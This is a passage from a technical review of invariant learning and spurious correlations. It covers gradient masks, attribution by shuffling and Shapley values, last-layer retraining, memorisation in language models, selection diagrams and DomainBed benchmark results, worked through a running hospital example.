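Pooled training reached 94.2% with favourable settings, even though Parascandolo and colleagues could not get it above chance with twice as many environments. Ordinary training can therefore sometimes learn the spirals. The stronger evidence for the AND-mask is in the left column, where nobody used test data to choose the settings and only the AND-mask did well.

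Another limitation of both masks is that they control which weights can change but do not alter the loss. After the network has found an invariant solution, training therefore continues to reduce the pooled loss wherever the mask allows, even if this makes the network worse in new environments.

Other researchers add a measure of how much gradients differ between environments to the loss. Shahtalebi and colleagues cite Koyama and Yamaguchi (2020), who reduce the variance of the gradients between environments, and Shi and colleagues (2021), who use the inner product of the gradients to encourage alignment. Parascandolo and colleagues considered a related measure, the angle between two gradients, but rejected it because a single number for the whole network does not identify which weights have conflicting gradients. Comparing every pair of examples would also take a lot of computation.

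Making the gradients equal does not reliably recover the mechanism either. In the running example with a = 1 and a = 2, the only linear predictor with identical gradients at both hospitals is 2·C. It correctly ignores the score but gives exposure twice the correct weight, and its error is 2, no better than always guessing 0. A moderate penalty would balance equal gradients against the ordinary loss, but it would still penalize the predictor C because the gradients for the unused score differ between the hospitals.

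### Is a shared function a mechanism?

Parascandolo and colleagues define a mechanism as a function that assigns a target to each input and is the same in every environment. Pearl also requires a mechanism to run from causes to effect, which a function can fail to do even if it is the same in every environment. For example, a barometer can reliably predict storms everywhere without causing them.

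The spirals are an example of this. The program that generates the data picks a class at random, then places a point on that class's spiral. In Pearl's terms, the class causes the position. Changing the class in the program would move the point to the other spiral, but moving the point afterwards would not change its class. The network learns the reverse function, from position to class. That function is the same in every environment because the spirals do not overlap, so a point's position determines its class. If they overlapped, the best prediction for a point in the shared region would depend on how common each class was, just as the probability that a patient with a fever has a particular disease depends on how common the disease is.

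In CoinRun, the shared function is a mechanism in Pearl's sense. The expert network calculates the probability of each action from an image, so changing the image can change the action. The imitator learns to approximate this calculation, also going from image to action. For the photographs in CIFAR-10, as for X-rays, whether the function is a mechanism depends on whether the label represents an annotator's judgement or the object itself.

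The published version of the paper brings the two definitions closer by interpreting an invariant mechanism as the distribution of the target given the causal features of the input. On this reading, the distribution should be invariant if it represents a causal mechanism. Inferring a mechanism from invariance still requires the assumptions behind invariant causal prediction, and agreement between gradients does not establish them. A network that passes the test may predict well in new environments, but predicting the effect of changing the input requires separate evidence about the direction of causation.

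## Attributing what was learned to mechanism or spurious signal

A network can classify every training example correctly by learning the mechanism, spurious signals, or some of each, so its accuracy on those examples does not show how much of each it learned. Parascandolo and colleagues created the spirals dataset to find out how much the mechanism and the spurious signals each contribute to the learning signal. But people who ask what a network has learned may mean something other than the learning signal.

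### Data, learning signal and finished model

An attribution claim can be about what the data contain, what the learning signal contains at a given training step, or what the finished model uses. The running example has an exact answer for each, and the answers differ.

Suppose all the patients come from the hospital with a = 1. The score S alone predicts better than the exposure C alone, with an error of 0.67 compared with 1. If a linear predictor starts with weights of zero, the gradients are −2 for C and −4 for S, so the first training step raises the weight on S twice as much as the weight on C. Yet training ends at (C + S)/2, which gives them equal weight.

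The gradients also change during training. With small steps, the weight on the spurious signal S rises to about 0.54 and then falls back to 0.5, while the weight on the cause C rises throughout. An engineer who looked only at the later gradients would see training lower the weight on S and raise the weight on C, and might wrongly conclude that the finished predictor would ignore S. At the end of training, the gradient is zero for both weights, although the predictor uses both S and C.

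The data can also contain a signal that the trained model does not use. If half the patients come from a hospital with a = 1 and half from one with a = −1, S predicts Y well within each hospital, but a model trained on the pooled data gives it no weight. Zech and colleagues found that a network could identify the hospital system from almost any chest X-ray, but that alone did not show that their pneumonia network relied on the hospital. They got better evidence by varying the pneumonia rates and retraining.

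### When either signal would be enough

Suppose two features, A and B, each match a yes-or-no label in every example, and half the labels are "yes". Guessing gives 50% accuracy, while a model with access to A, B or both can reach 100%. Together the features add 50 percentage points, but there are several ways to attribute this gain to A and B.

| Way of assigning credit | Credit to A | Credit to B | Total |
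|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy lost when one feature is missing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy gained from one feature alone | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Shapley value | 25 | 25 | 50 |

Removing one feature at a time attributes none of the improvement to A or B, while adding one at a time attributes all of it to each. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, averages a feature's contribution over every possible order of adding the features. A contributes 50 points if it comes before B and nothing if it comes after, so its average is 25.

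The Shapley credits have the right total, but they are split equally because of a rule that interchangeable features must receive equal credit, not because of how a particular network works. The split is the same whether a network uses only A, only B, or both. If B stopped matching the label, a network that used only A would still be right every time, while one that used only B would do no better than guessing.

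Telling these networks apart requires examples in which A and B disagree. The original data contain none, but an analyst can create some by shuffling the values of B among the examples. If a trained network's accuracy drops to 50%, it was using only B, and if its accuracy stays at 100%, it was not using B. Shuffling intervenes on the input of a fixed model, so it measures what that model uses, whereas the table describes what the data make possible.

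The problem can arise even when signals are not perfectly redundant. In the running example with a = 1, C and S together reduce the error by 1.5, from 2 to 0.5. The Shapley values for this reduction are 0.58 for C and 0.92 for S. The spurious signal gets 61% of the credit, even though the predictor weights both signals equally and only C causes Y. This kind of credit measures how useful a signal is in one environment, where a spurious signal can be more useful than the mechanism.

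### Shuffling the spirals and the shortcuts

In the spirals dataset, the mechanism and the shortcuts are redundant, because either is enough to classify the training examples. However, a program generated the data, so Parascandolo and colleagues knew which numbers belonged to each and could separate them:

1. They took a network with random weights and calculated its average gradient on the original data.
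2. They shuffled the spiral coordinates among the examples. The coordinates no longer predicted the label, so the useful signal in the gradient came from the shortcuts.
3. They returned to the original data and shuffled the shortcut numbers instead, which left only the signal from the mechanism.
4. They compared the original gradient with each of the other two, by calculating the correlation across the network's weights.
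5. They repeated the comparison at different thresholds of the AND-mask, which blocks updates to a weight unless enough environments agree on the sign of its gradient.

Without the mask, the gradient had a correlation of about 0.4 with the mechanism gradient, so the mechanism's signal was present from the start, but the shortcuts obscured it. Raising the mask's threshold suppressed the shortcut gradients, and with a threshold close to 1, most of the remaining components contained signal from the mechanism.

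The researchers also tried the opposite rule, an XOR-mask, which keeps only the gradients that conflict across environments. The correlation with the mechanism gradient fell sharply. This is a useful control because both masks discard part of the gradient. If discarding components were enough to reveal the mechanism, the XOR-mask should have done so too.

If the original gradient were the sum of two uncorrelated parts, one from the mechanism and one from the shortcuts, a correlation of 0.4 would imply that the mechanism accounted for only 16% of the variance. The shortcut part would be about 2.3 times as large as the mechanism part. A correlation of 0.4 therefore does not mean that the mechanism supplied 40% of the gradient.

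When the weights are zero, the running example has exactly this additive form. The original gradient for C and S is (−2, −4). Shuffling S among the patients leaves (−2, 0), shuffling C leaves (0, −4), and the two add up to the original. The cosine of the angle between two gradients, a measure similar to their correlation, is 0.45 between the original gradient and the one with S shuffled, and 0.89 between the original and the one with C shuffled.

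### Why the method needs artificial data and an untrained network

An analyst can shuffle the mechanism by itself only if it has its own columns. If the dataset instead contains M₁ = C + S and M₂ = C − S, where C is the causal signal and S is the spurious one, shuffling M₁ disrupts both signals and leaves part of both in M₂. Pixels have the same problem on a much larger scale.

Separate columns do not always separate the causes either. In the running example, the gradient for S is −4 partly because patients with high exposure are more severely ill and so receive higher scores. Half of this gradient would disappear if exposure did not vary. Shuffling the column for C does not remove that half, because the scores still reflect the patients' original exposures. The spirals avoid this problem because position on the spiral and the shortcuts do not influence each other.

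The network must also be untrained, or nearly so. Suppose training in the running example has reached (C + S)/2, where the original gradient is (0, 0). Shuffling S now gives a gradient of (−1, 3), and shuffling C gives (1, −1). These no longer add up to the original gradient, and they can't be compared with its direction because a zero gradient has none. The 3 arises because the predictor relies on S, so it makes large errors when the scores belong to the wrong patients, and lowering the weight on S would reduce those errors. It therefore doesn't measure how much the predictor is learning from the score. A network with random weights has little to unlearn because its outputs have no systematic relation to the labels yet.

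The experiment is therefore good evidence about the learning signal at the start of training on one dataset, but it does not measure what the network uses after thousands of steps. For the spirals, evidence of what the network uses by then comes from the test data, where the shortcuts are random.

### Replacing the background of a photograph

Photographs don't record an object and its surroundings as separate variables, but image generators can now change one and keep the other. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (Yadav, Sharma and Yadav, 2026) uses this to train networks on Waterbirds, a standard dataset that combines photographs of birds with backgrounds of land or water. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Only 240 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land or a landbird on water, so the background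 is a strong spurious signal.

Their software finds the bird, traces its outline, and uses a diffusion model to repaint the background from a prompt such as "lake" or "forest". Each training image gets four new versions. The network first learns to produce similar internal features for different versions of the same bird. It then learns to classify the birds, with extra weight on whichever combination of bird and background has the highest loss.

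The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background. It was 92.5% for this method and 70.8% for ordinary training. But the new method uses background labels, and ordinary training does not. Group DRO, an existing method that also gives extra weight to the worst group but uses no generated images, reached 91.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points across runs. When Yadav and colleagues applied Group DRO directly to the generated images, without first teaching the network to match versions of the same bird, it reached only 89.6%.

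The 21.7-point improvement over ordinary training combines the effects of new images, an extra stage of training and a different loss, so it does not measure how much the ordinary network relied on backgrounds. The method has a clearer advantage on MetaShift, another collection of photographs, where it reaches 81.7%, compared with 67.1% for Group DRO.

An analyst could use the same image generator for attribution by repainting the backgrounds of a trained network's test images and counting how many predictions change. Yadav and colleagues did not run this test, since they left the test images unchanged. It would measure reliance on the background but not on other spurious signals, such as the lighting on the bird itself, and the repainting could introduce new clues. The researchers acknowledge that their results already depend on the quality and diversity of the generated images.

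### Features that a network has learned but barely uses

A simpler version of this test replaces the background with plain grey. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained networks on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird in 50%, 95% or 100% of the training images. They tested each network on ordinary images and on images with grey backgrounds.

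| Training images where background matches bird | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary images | Worst-group accuracy, grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The network in the last row never saw a bird against the wrong background in training, and it usually misclassified the worst group. When the background was removed, it recognised birds almost as well as the network trained on balanced data. It had learned features for both the bird and the background, and when the two conflicted, the background usually determined its prediction. The score a network gave to each class was also close to the sum of the scores it gave to the bird alone and the background alone. This case is unusually convenient because a prediction can be divided between the two.

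However, the networks were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, before they were trained on Waterbirds. Their features for birds may come largely from that earlier training, so the table is evidence of what the finished networks could do, but not of what they learned from Waterbirds.

The researchers therefore also trained networks from scratch on images made of two halves. The top half was a handwritten 0 or 1, and the bottom half was a harder image to classify, such as a coat or a dress. When both halves matched the label in every training example, as A and B do in the redundancy example, the networks relied entirely on the digit. They had 0% accuracy on images whose halves conflicted.

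Blacking out the top half of the image doesn't reliably show whether a network has learned anything about the bottom half. The network may still base its answer on the top half, because an empty space looks more like a 1, which has fewer white pixels, than a 0. The researchers instead took the features from the network's last convolutional layer and trained a simple classifier on them, using examples in which the digit in the top half no longer predicted the label. When the bottom half was clothing or another digit, this classifier was highly accurate even on examples where the halves conflicted. It failed when the bottom half was a photograph of a car or truck and the top digit matched the label in all of the network's training data. When the digit matched the label in 99% or 95% of that data, the classifier succeeded for every kind of image they tried.

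The networks had encoded the harder feature, but it had almost no influence on their answers, so "what the model uses" could mean either what it encodes or what affects its answers. A classifier trained on a network's internal features measures what can be extracted from them, which may be much more than the network itself extracts.

### Retraining the last layer

The same study turned this measurement into a training method called deep feature reweighting. The method first trains a network in the ordinary way. It then discards the last layer, which combines the network's features into a score for each class, and trains a new one on a small dataset in which every combination of label and spurious feature is equally common. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. On photographs of celebrities, where the task is to identify blond hair and the spurious signal is sex, it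 rose from 46.9% to 88.3%.

From these results, Kirichenko and colleagues argued that the problem lies in how networks weight features, not in the features themselves. Their own experiment with texture suggests a limit to this argument. When an image has the shape of one object and the texture of another, a standard ImageNet network follows the shape in 21.4% of the cases where it chooses either. Retraining the last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, but training the whole network on them raised it to 81.4%. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) applied last-layer retraining to medical data and found that it could improve worst-group accuracy, but that the retrained models remained susceptible to spurious correlations.

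*Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) reported that retraining the last layer could work surprisingly well even without group labels. This seemed to suggest that retraining could favour the mechanism by itself. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) reported measurements that did not support their first explanation, which was that ordinary training compresses all the examples of a class towards one point, dominated by the largest group, and that fresh data avoids this.

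They then varied the ratio of small groups to large ones from 0.05 to 1, separately in the original training data and the retraining data. Retraining improved results significantly only when the retraining data were better balanced than the original data, and it made results worse when they were less balanced. On two of the four datasets, including Waterbirds, accuracy after retraining had a correlation above 0.9 with the accuracy of ordinary training at the same balance. Hill and colleagues conclude that earlier methods without group labels had improved the balance indirectly. One of them gives more weight to examples on which the first network did badly, which often come from the small groups.

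The running example behaves the same way. If a network has learned C and S as features, retraining its last layer on new patients from the hospital with a = 1 gives (C + S)/2 again, however many patients there are. If half the new patients come from a hospital with a = −1, the result is C alone. The information that S is spurious comes from the choice of retraining data. Successful retraining shows that the features contain the mechanism, but the analyst must already know which signal to balance.

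### Crediting the training examples

Another approach to attribution traces a model's behaviour to individual training examples. It can identify which patients' records reduced the error on a new patient, but each record contains both C and S.

Suppose a linear predictor starts with weights of zero and takes one step of gradient descent on a single record, with a learning rate of 0.01. For each of two possible records, the table shows the resulting prediction for a new patient with C = 2 and Y = 2. If the score has no noise, that patient's score is 2 at a hospital with a = 1 and −2 at one with a = −1.

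| Training record | New weights on C and S | Prediction if a = 1 | Prediction if a = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C = 1, Y = 2, S = 3 | 0.04 and 0.12 | 0.32 | −0.16 |
| C = 3, Y = 2, S = 1 | 0.12 and 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.16 |

At the hospital with a = 1, the high-score record and the high-exposure record each reduce the squared error from 4 to 2.82, so they receive the same credit. But the high-score record mainly increased the weight on S, while the high-exposure record mainly increased the weight on C. This difference is visible only in a patient whose two signals conflict. At the hospital with a = −1, the high-score record raises the error to 4.67, and the high-exposure record lowers it to 3.39.

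*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) uses a much more detailed method of this kind. The method takes the change in a model's loss on a given text at each training step and divides it into contributions from the training sequences in that step and from other parts of the update. Each contribution is the product of three factors: how sensitive the loss is to weight changes, how far the sequence moved the weights, and how closely that movement pointed in the direction that would reduce the loss.

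The researchers applied the method to Pythia, a family of language models with public training data and many saved intermediate versions. They counted a sequence as memorised if the model, given its first 32 tokens, reproduced the next 32 exactly. Updates from the rest of the training data tended to increase the loss on memorised sequences that appeared more than five times, which may explain why the model needed repeated exposure to them. There was little such interference for memorised sequences that appeared five times or fewer.

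The saved versions lacked some of the information needed to reconstruct the original updates, so Eichin and colleagues simulated an update for each version. They also divided the contributions among the model's layers and found that the lower layers were most involved in memorisation. But neither division separates the signals within a sequence. A news report about football can teach a model grammar, the rules of the game, and that a certain player appears in articles about a certain club. The method gives the report a single credit in each layer for all three.

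### Experiments with a known grammar

If researchers write the rules that generate the data, they can calculate how well a model could do by using only those rules. *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott, 2026) does this with an artificial language of 60 words, ten in each of six categories (A to E and U). Every sentence has one word from each of A to E, in that order, and a word from U at the beginning or the end.

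A model that has learned nothing about the language assigns equal probability to all 60 words in each of the six positions, so specifying a sentence takes 6·log₂60 = 35.44 bits. With a model that has learned the grammar, it takes one bit for the position of U and log₂10 bits for each word, or 20.93 bits in total. Learning the grammar therefore saves 14.51 bits per sentence. If a model saves more than this on average on its training sentences, it must also have learned which sentences those were.

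The training data used 50,000 of the 100,000 possible combinations of words from A to E. Three small language models trained on this data for a million steps, or 128 passes. Early on, the savings for training sentences and for sentences with unseen combinations grew together towards 14.51 bits. In the smallest model, both stayed close to that value. In the two larger models, the savings later rose above it for training sentences and fell below it for unseen ones, most strongly in the largest model.

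Memorising exactly which half of the combinations appeared in training could reduce a model's loss by only one more bit per sentence. Yet the largest model became much worse at predicting unseen sentences as it achieved part of that reduction.

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues tested what a model's correct answers were based on. They used a language in which a word from category M is always followed by one from category N. They then created an artificial word by averaging the model's internal vectors for all the M words. After 300 training steps, the largest model had learned to predict an N word after the artificial word. After 500,000 steps, it no longer did so but still tended to predict N words after real M words, so a test using only real words would have missed the loss of the general category.

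### Experiments with known errors

Wrong labels can also separate memorisation from a general rule, because the two lead to different answers. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on 40,000 additions of four-digit numbers, 5% of which had wrong answers. For example, the training data might give 3012 + 2473 as 7143 instead of 5485. Every digit of a wrong answer differed from the correct one, so a model could not produce any of them by adding correctly. The researchers focused on the first digit of the answer.

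After about 4,000 steps, the model gave the correct digit for nearly all the mislabelled sums, although its training data contained only wrong answers for them. After about 5,000 steps, it began to memorise the wrong answers. By the end of training, it reproduced them almost perfectly and still added new numbers correctly.

The model still calculated the correct answers internally. Du and colleagues converted the activity in each layer into a predicted digit, using the same step that produces the model's final output. For mislabelled sums, the third of the four layers gave the correct digit about 50% of the time and the memorised one about 10%. The last layer gave the correct digit close to 0% of the time and the memorised one close to 100%.

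A similar dependence appeared in questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" To answer by reasoning, a model must first identify Adam's mentor. Recalling a memorised wrong answer does not require this step, yet removing the mentor's identity from the model's internal activity made the model less likely to give that answer. Memorisation had built on the general reasoning method instead of replacing it, so separate parts of the network for memory and reasoning cannot entirely explain the wrong answers.

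In both of these studies, the models learned the general rule before they memorised much. Eichin and colleagues found instead that much of the memorisation in Pythia took place within the first 10,000 steps, before or while the models acquired basic grammar. The studies do not directly contradict each other, since Pythia learned from real text, where some sequences appear many times, and English takes longer to learn than a six-category grammar. Du and colleagues also note that networks sometimes generalise only after a long period of memorising, called grokking. The order seems to depend on the data and the model, so an engineer cannot assume that early learning reflects the mechanism.

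### Memorising an example and learning a spurious signal

Parascandolo and colleagues call the gradient from the shortcuts the memorisation signal, but a shortcut usually differs from a memorised answer, which applies to only one example, because it also predicts the labels of new examples from the same environment. The table shows the difference for predictors trained at the hospital with a = 1. One of these predictors, the lookup table, stores the severity of each training patient's illness and predicts 0 for anyone else.

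| Predictor | Error on training patients | Error on new patients, same hospital | Error at a hospital with a = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| (C + S)/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Testing on new patients from the same hospital shows that the lookup table doesn't generalise, but it also makes (C + S)/2 look better than C. Methods that prevent memorisation may therefore still let a model learn spurious signals.

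The spirals are a borderline case, because a network that learns the 32 lists of shortcut numbers has memorised the environments, not the individual examples. If every environment contained only one example, memorising environments would be the same as memorising examples, which is why the AND-mask helped prevent networks from memorising wrong labels when each photograph was treated as an environment.

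An analyst who knows the grammar can distinguish all three kinds of learning. Suppose the training sentences in the artificial language all came from a source that always put the U word at the end. A model that learned this habit would save 15.51 bits per sentence, one more than the 14.51 the grammar justifies, on both its training sentences and unseen sentences from the same source. If it had memorised its training sentences instead, it would show the extra saving only on those. An analyst who did not know the grammar would not have the 14.51-bit figure for comparison, and would have no reason to suspect that the position of U was a habit of the source and not a rule of the language.

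## What performance in a new environment shows

Performance in a new environment does not reliably show whether a model has learned the mechanism or relies on a spurious signal. In the running example, a model can learn the mechanism and still fail in a new environment, or rely on a spurious signal and still work there.

Suppose training at the hospital with a = 1 produces the predictor (C + S)/2, which relies on the score S. At a new hospital with a = 2, its error is 0.5, the same as at the first hospital, while the error of C alone is 1. (C + S)/2 beats C at every hospital where a lies between about 0.38 and 2.62. An engineer who tested it at five such hospitals would see it beat C at all of them, and might wrongly conclude that it had learned how exposure causes illness.

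A drop in accuracy is just as ambiguous, because it can happen even when the causal mechanism stays the same. Suppose 90% of people exposed to a toxin fall ill, compared with 40% of everyone else. The best rule predicts illness only for exposed people, and is right for 90% of them and 60% of the others. If 80% of patients at one hospital were exposed and 20% at another, the rule is 84% accurate at the first and 66% accurate at the second, although the toxin works the same way at both.

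The causal mechanism can also change. If the toxin is twice as harmful at the new hospital, so that Y := 2C + U, the predictor C has an error of 2. The error of (C + S)/2 is 0.75, because the score reflects how ill the patients are. Interpreting a test result therefore requires knowing which mechanisms differ between the two environments.

### Selection diagrams

Pearl and Bareinboim developed the theory of transportability during the 2010s to determine when an analyst can calculate a result for one environment from data gathered in another. Its main tool is the selection diagram, a causal graph with an extra "selection node" that represents the differences between the two environments. Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025) describe how to draw one in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*. The analyst draws an arrow from the selection node to every variable whose equation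 or noise distribution might differ between the environments. Leaving out an arrow is a stronger claim than drawing one, because the analyst is then assuming that the variable's mechanism is the same in both.

The relation between Y and a set of features carries over unchanged if, once those features are known, the selection node gives no further information about Y. One can check this from the graph. For the chain C → Y → S, the results are:

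| Selection node points to | Y given C | Y given S | Y given C and S |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Same | May change | Same |
| S | Same | May change | May change |
| Y | May change | May change | May change |

If the hospitals differ only in their patients' exposures, the first row applies, and (C + S)/2 remains the best predictor at the new hospital. Good performance there would therefore not be evidence that the predictor ignores S.

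Transportability covers more than invariance, because an analyst can sometimes calculate how a relation has changed. Suppose the variance of C is 4 at the new hospital, and the analyst has exposure data from there but no diagnoses. The analyst can combine these exposures with the equations for Y and S from the old hospital to calculate that the slope for predicting Y from S has risen from 2/3 to 5/6, and then correct the predictor.

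Jalaldoust and colleagues also give an example in which the causal predictor is stable but far from the best. The target Y depends on whether an odd number of ten yes-or-no causes are present, and a hidden variable reverses the answer 20% of the time. A signal W copies the hidden variable, with an error rate that varies between environments. Another signal, Z, is an effect of Y that copies Y 90% of the time and W otherwise, in every environment. The error rates below follow from their equations and differ from their published table by up to two percentage points.

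| Features used | First training environment | Second training environment | New environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten causes and W | 1% | 2% | 50% |
| Ten causes | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Z | 4.5% | 5% | 5% |

Pooled training would choose the predictor in the first row, which is no better than a coin toss in the new environment. But an engineer who used only causes as predictors would make four times as many errors there as one who used Z. Z remains reliable because the selection node has no arrow into it. Knowledge about how Z arises justifies leaving out that arrow, since the training data could not guarantee that Z's mechanism would stay the same.

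### Bounds on the error

The source data and the diagram often do not determine how well a predictor will do in the new environment. More data from the same sources would not help, because several models of the new environment would still fit everything the analyst knows. Jalaldoust and colleagues propose calculating the worst error among those models, an approach they call partial transportability.

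For example, suppose 30% of patients were exposed to a toxin. Of these, 80% are ill, compared with 10% of the rest. A nurse judges whether each patient is ill and is right 90% of the time. One predictor classifies a patient as ill only if the patient was exposed and the nurse judged them ill. It is wrong for 10% of the unexposed patients and 10% of the exposed ones, so its error rate is 10%. A predictor that uses exposure alone has an error rate of 13%.

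At a new hospital, nurses may rate patients in any way, but nothing else has changed. Errors on unexposed patients still amount to 7% of all patients, because the predictor doesn't use the rating for them. For exposed patients, the predictor could be anywhere from always right to always wrong. Its overall error rate is therefore between 7% and 37%, while the predictor that uses only exposure stays at 13%. Whether to use the rating depends on how much one expects nurses' rating habits to vary.

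The calculation is much harder with many variables. Jalaldoust and colleagues represent the unknown mechanisms with neural networks, sharing the parts of each network that are common to several environments according to the diagram. They then search for the worst case by gradient descent. A second algorithm uses these worst cases to look for the predictor with the lowest guaranteed error. Any such guarantee depends on the diagram being correct.

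### DomainBed

Most tests of invariant learning don't use a selection diagram. Researchers train models on several environments and compare their accuracy on one that was held out. In 2020 the published results were hard to compare because each group used its own networks, datasets and ways of choosing settings. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced a common test called DomainBed and compared nine methods on it under the same conditions.

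DomainBed has seven collections of images, including one of photographs, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object, one of pictures from wildlife cameras in different places, and Colored MNIST. Each environment in a collection serves in turn as the test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random combinations of settings for each method and test environment and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

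They also compared three rules for choosing among the 20 combinations. The first uses held-out images from the training environments. The second leaves out each training environment in turn and tests a model trained on the others on it. The third uses images from the test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider the third a valid test, and include it only to show what better selection might achieve. The table gives average accuracy over all seven collections, and on Colored MNIST alone.

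| Settings chosen on | Pooled training | IRM | Best of the nine methods | Pooled training, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images from training environments | 67.0% | 66.0% | 67.2% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Each training environment in turn | 63.8% | 62.9% | 64.7% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Images from test environment | 68.9% | 69.2% | 69.4% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

No method beat pooled training by more than one percentage point on average, whichever rule they used. On four of the collections, their pooled training also beat the best results they found in earlier publications. They suspect this was because of a larger network, careful tuning and strong data augmentation, which means altering the training images at random. They cropped and flipped images, shifted their colours and turned some grey in all the collections except the two based on MNIST. They describe augmentation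 as a way of removing features, since a network trained on the same object in many colours is less likely to rely on colour. Augmenting images in this way uses prior knowledge about which features should not matter.

Shahtalebi and colleagues later tested the AND-mask and the SAND-mask, which restrict updates on which the environments disagree, on DomainBed. Neither mask did as well as pooled training on average.

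| Method | Average, settings chosen on training environments | Average, settings chosen on test environment | Colored MNIST, settings chosen on training environments | Colored MNIST, settings chosen on test environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 66.6% | 68.7% | 51.5% | 57.8% |
| AND-mask | 65.5% | 67.5% | 51.3% | 58.6% |
| SAND-mask | 64.6% | 67.2% | 51.8% | 62.3% |

On Colored MNIST, the choice of selection rule changes the SAND-mask's accuracy by 10.5 percentage points. When the network is selected using images from the training environments, the SAND-mask is only 0.3 points ahead of pooled training. IRM showed the same pattern. If colour usually agrees with the label in both training environments, images held out from them have the same misleading colours, so a network that relies on colour gets a higher validation score than one that reads the digit. The training method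 may produce some networks that ignore colour, but this selection rule will reject them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore regard a method as incomplete unless it includes a selection rule.

Average accuracy can also hide the most important result. A network that scored 73% in each of the environments where colour usually agrees with the label and 10% in the reversed one would average 52%, close to most of the scores above. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) describes a method that was competitive with others on average accuracy but outperformed all of them in the worst environment.

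DomainBed is good evidence that specialised methods improved little on well-executed pooled training on these images, but weaker evidence about reliance on spurious signals. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that in every collection except Colored MNIST, changing the environment changes how the images look but probably not how the label depends on the image. A network that has seen photographs and sketches of dogs may fail to recognise a cartoon dog because it looks unfamiliar, even if the network never relied on a spurious signal.

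### Causal features in tables of personal data

With photographs, it is hard to tell whether a network relied on causes, but a table of personal data has named columns, so researchers can choose which ones a model receives. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, used this to test whether models restricted to causes do better in new environments. They collected 16 yes-or-no prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with data from more than one environment.

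They sorted the columns by consulting research on each subject and a medical practitioner:

- A feature is *causal* if it almost certainly affects the target and the target could hardly affect it.
- It is *arguably causal* if it is causal, if influence may run in both directions, or if an effect on the target is plausible but uncertain.
- It is *anti-causal* if the target almost certainly affects it and the reverse is hard to argue.

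In the diabetes task, where the environments are racial groups, the causal features are sex, education, marital status and former smoking. Obesity is only arguably causal, because insulin therapy can cause weight gain. High blood pressure is anti-causal, because diabetes raises the risk of it. The strict definition left very few features in some tasks.

| Task | All features | Arguably causal | Causal | Anti-causal |
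|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 | 6 |
| Unemployment | 26 | 21 | 11 | 3 |
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| Voting | 54 | 36 | 8 | none listed |
| Hospital mortality | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | none listed |

For each set of columns, Nastl and Hardt trained a wide range of models, tried 50 settings for each, and chose the best on data from the old environment. In all 16 tasks, the models with every column were more accurate than those with only causal columns, in both the old environment and the new one. Models with the arguably causal columns came in between. The causal models' accuracy did not drop less than the other models' in the new environment. Adding anti-causal columns to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new environment.

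Eight tasks had enough training environments for methods such as IRM and the AND-mask. These methods typically did no better than standard models trained on one of the two causal selections. Invariant causal prediction and other methods that search for causes did not find a better set of columns than the arguably causal one.

Nastl and Hardt doubt that data of this kind meet the assumptions of the theory that causal coefficients have the lowest worst-case error, though they do not claim to have refuted the theory itself. They argue that supporters of causal methods should now produce real datasets on which the methods succeed.

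### Why using every column worked better

One reason is that dropping columns discards information. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary*, Wan, Gorantla and colleagues (2026) studied the Markov boundary, the smallest set of columns that makes all the others redundant for predicting the target. It consists of the target's direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. In the running example, it contains both C and S, so even the ideal set of columns for a single environment includes the spurious signal.

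Six kinds of model were trained on each of 3,450 artificial tables, which had 1,000 rows and between 40 and 1,000 columns. Giving a model only the columns in the true boundary, instead of the full table, cut the median error by 35% for ridge regression, which keeps every column it receives. The reduction was only 2% for LASSO, which discards weak columns by itself, and 12% for TabPFN, a neural network pre-trained on artificial tables.

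But analysts with real data have to estimate the boundary, and doing so removed most of the advantage. With TabPFN, the boundary estimated by the most reliable of three methods beat the full table in 16% to 39% of tasks. None of the three methods could handle more than 200 columns within the computing budget, although knowing the boundary helps most in larger tables.

Wan and colleagues found that leaving out a column that belongs to the boundary usually raises error more than adding an irrelevant one. With 1,000 patients from the hospital with a = 1, adding an irrelevant column to C and S raises the expected error by about 0.0005. Leaving out S raises it by 0.5, and collecting data from more patients does not reduce that increase. A strict selection that keeps 5 of 7,491 columns risks leaving out many boundary columns. However, the study assumes that the boundary is the same in the training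 and test data, so it explains the loss of accuracy in an old environment better than it explains results in a new one.

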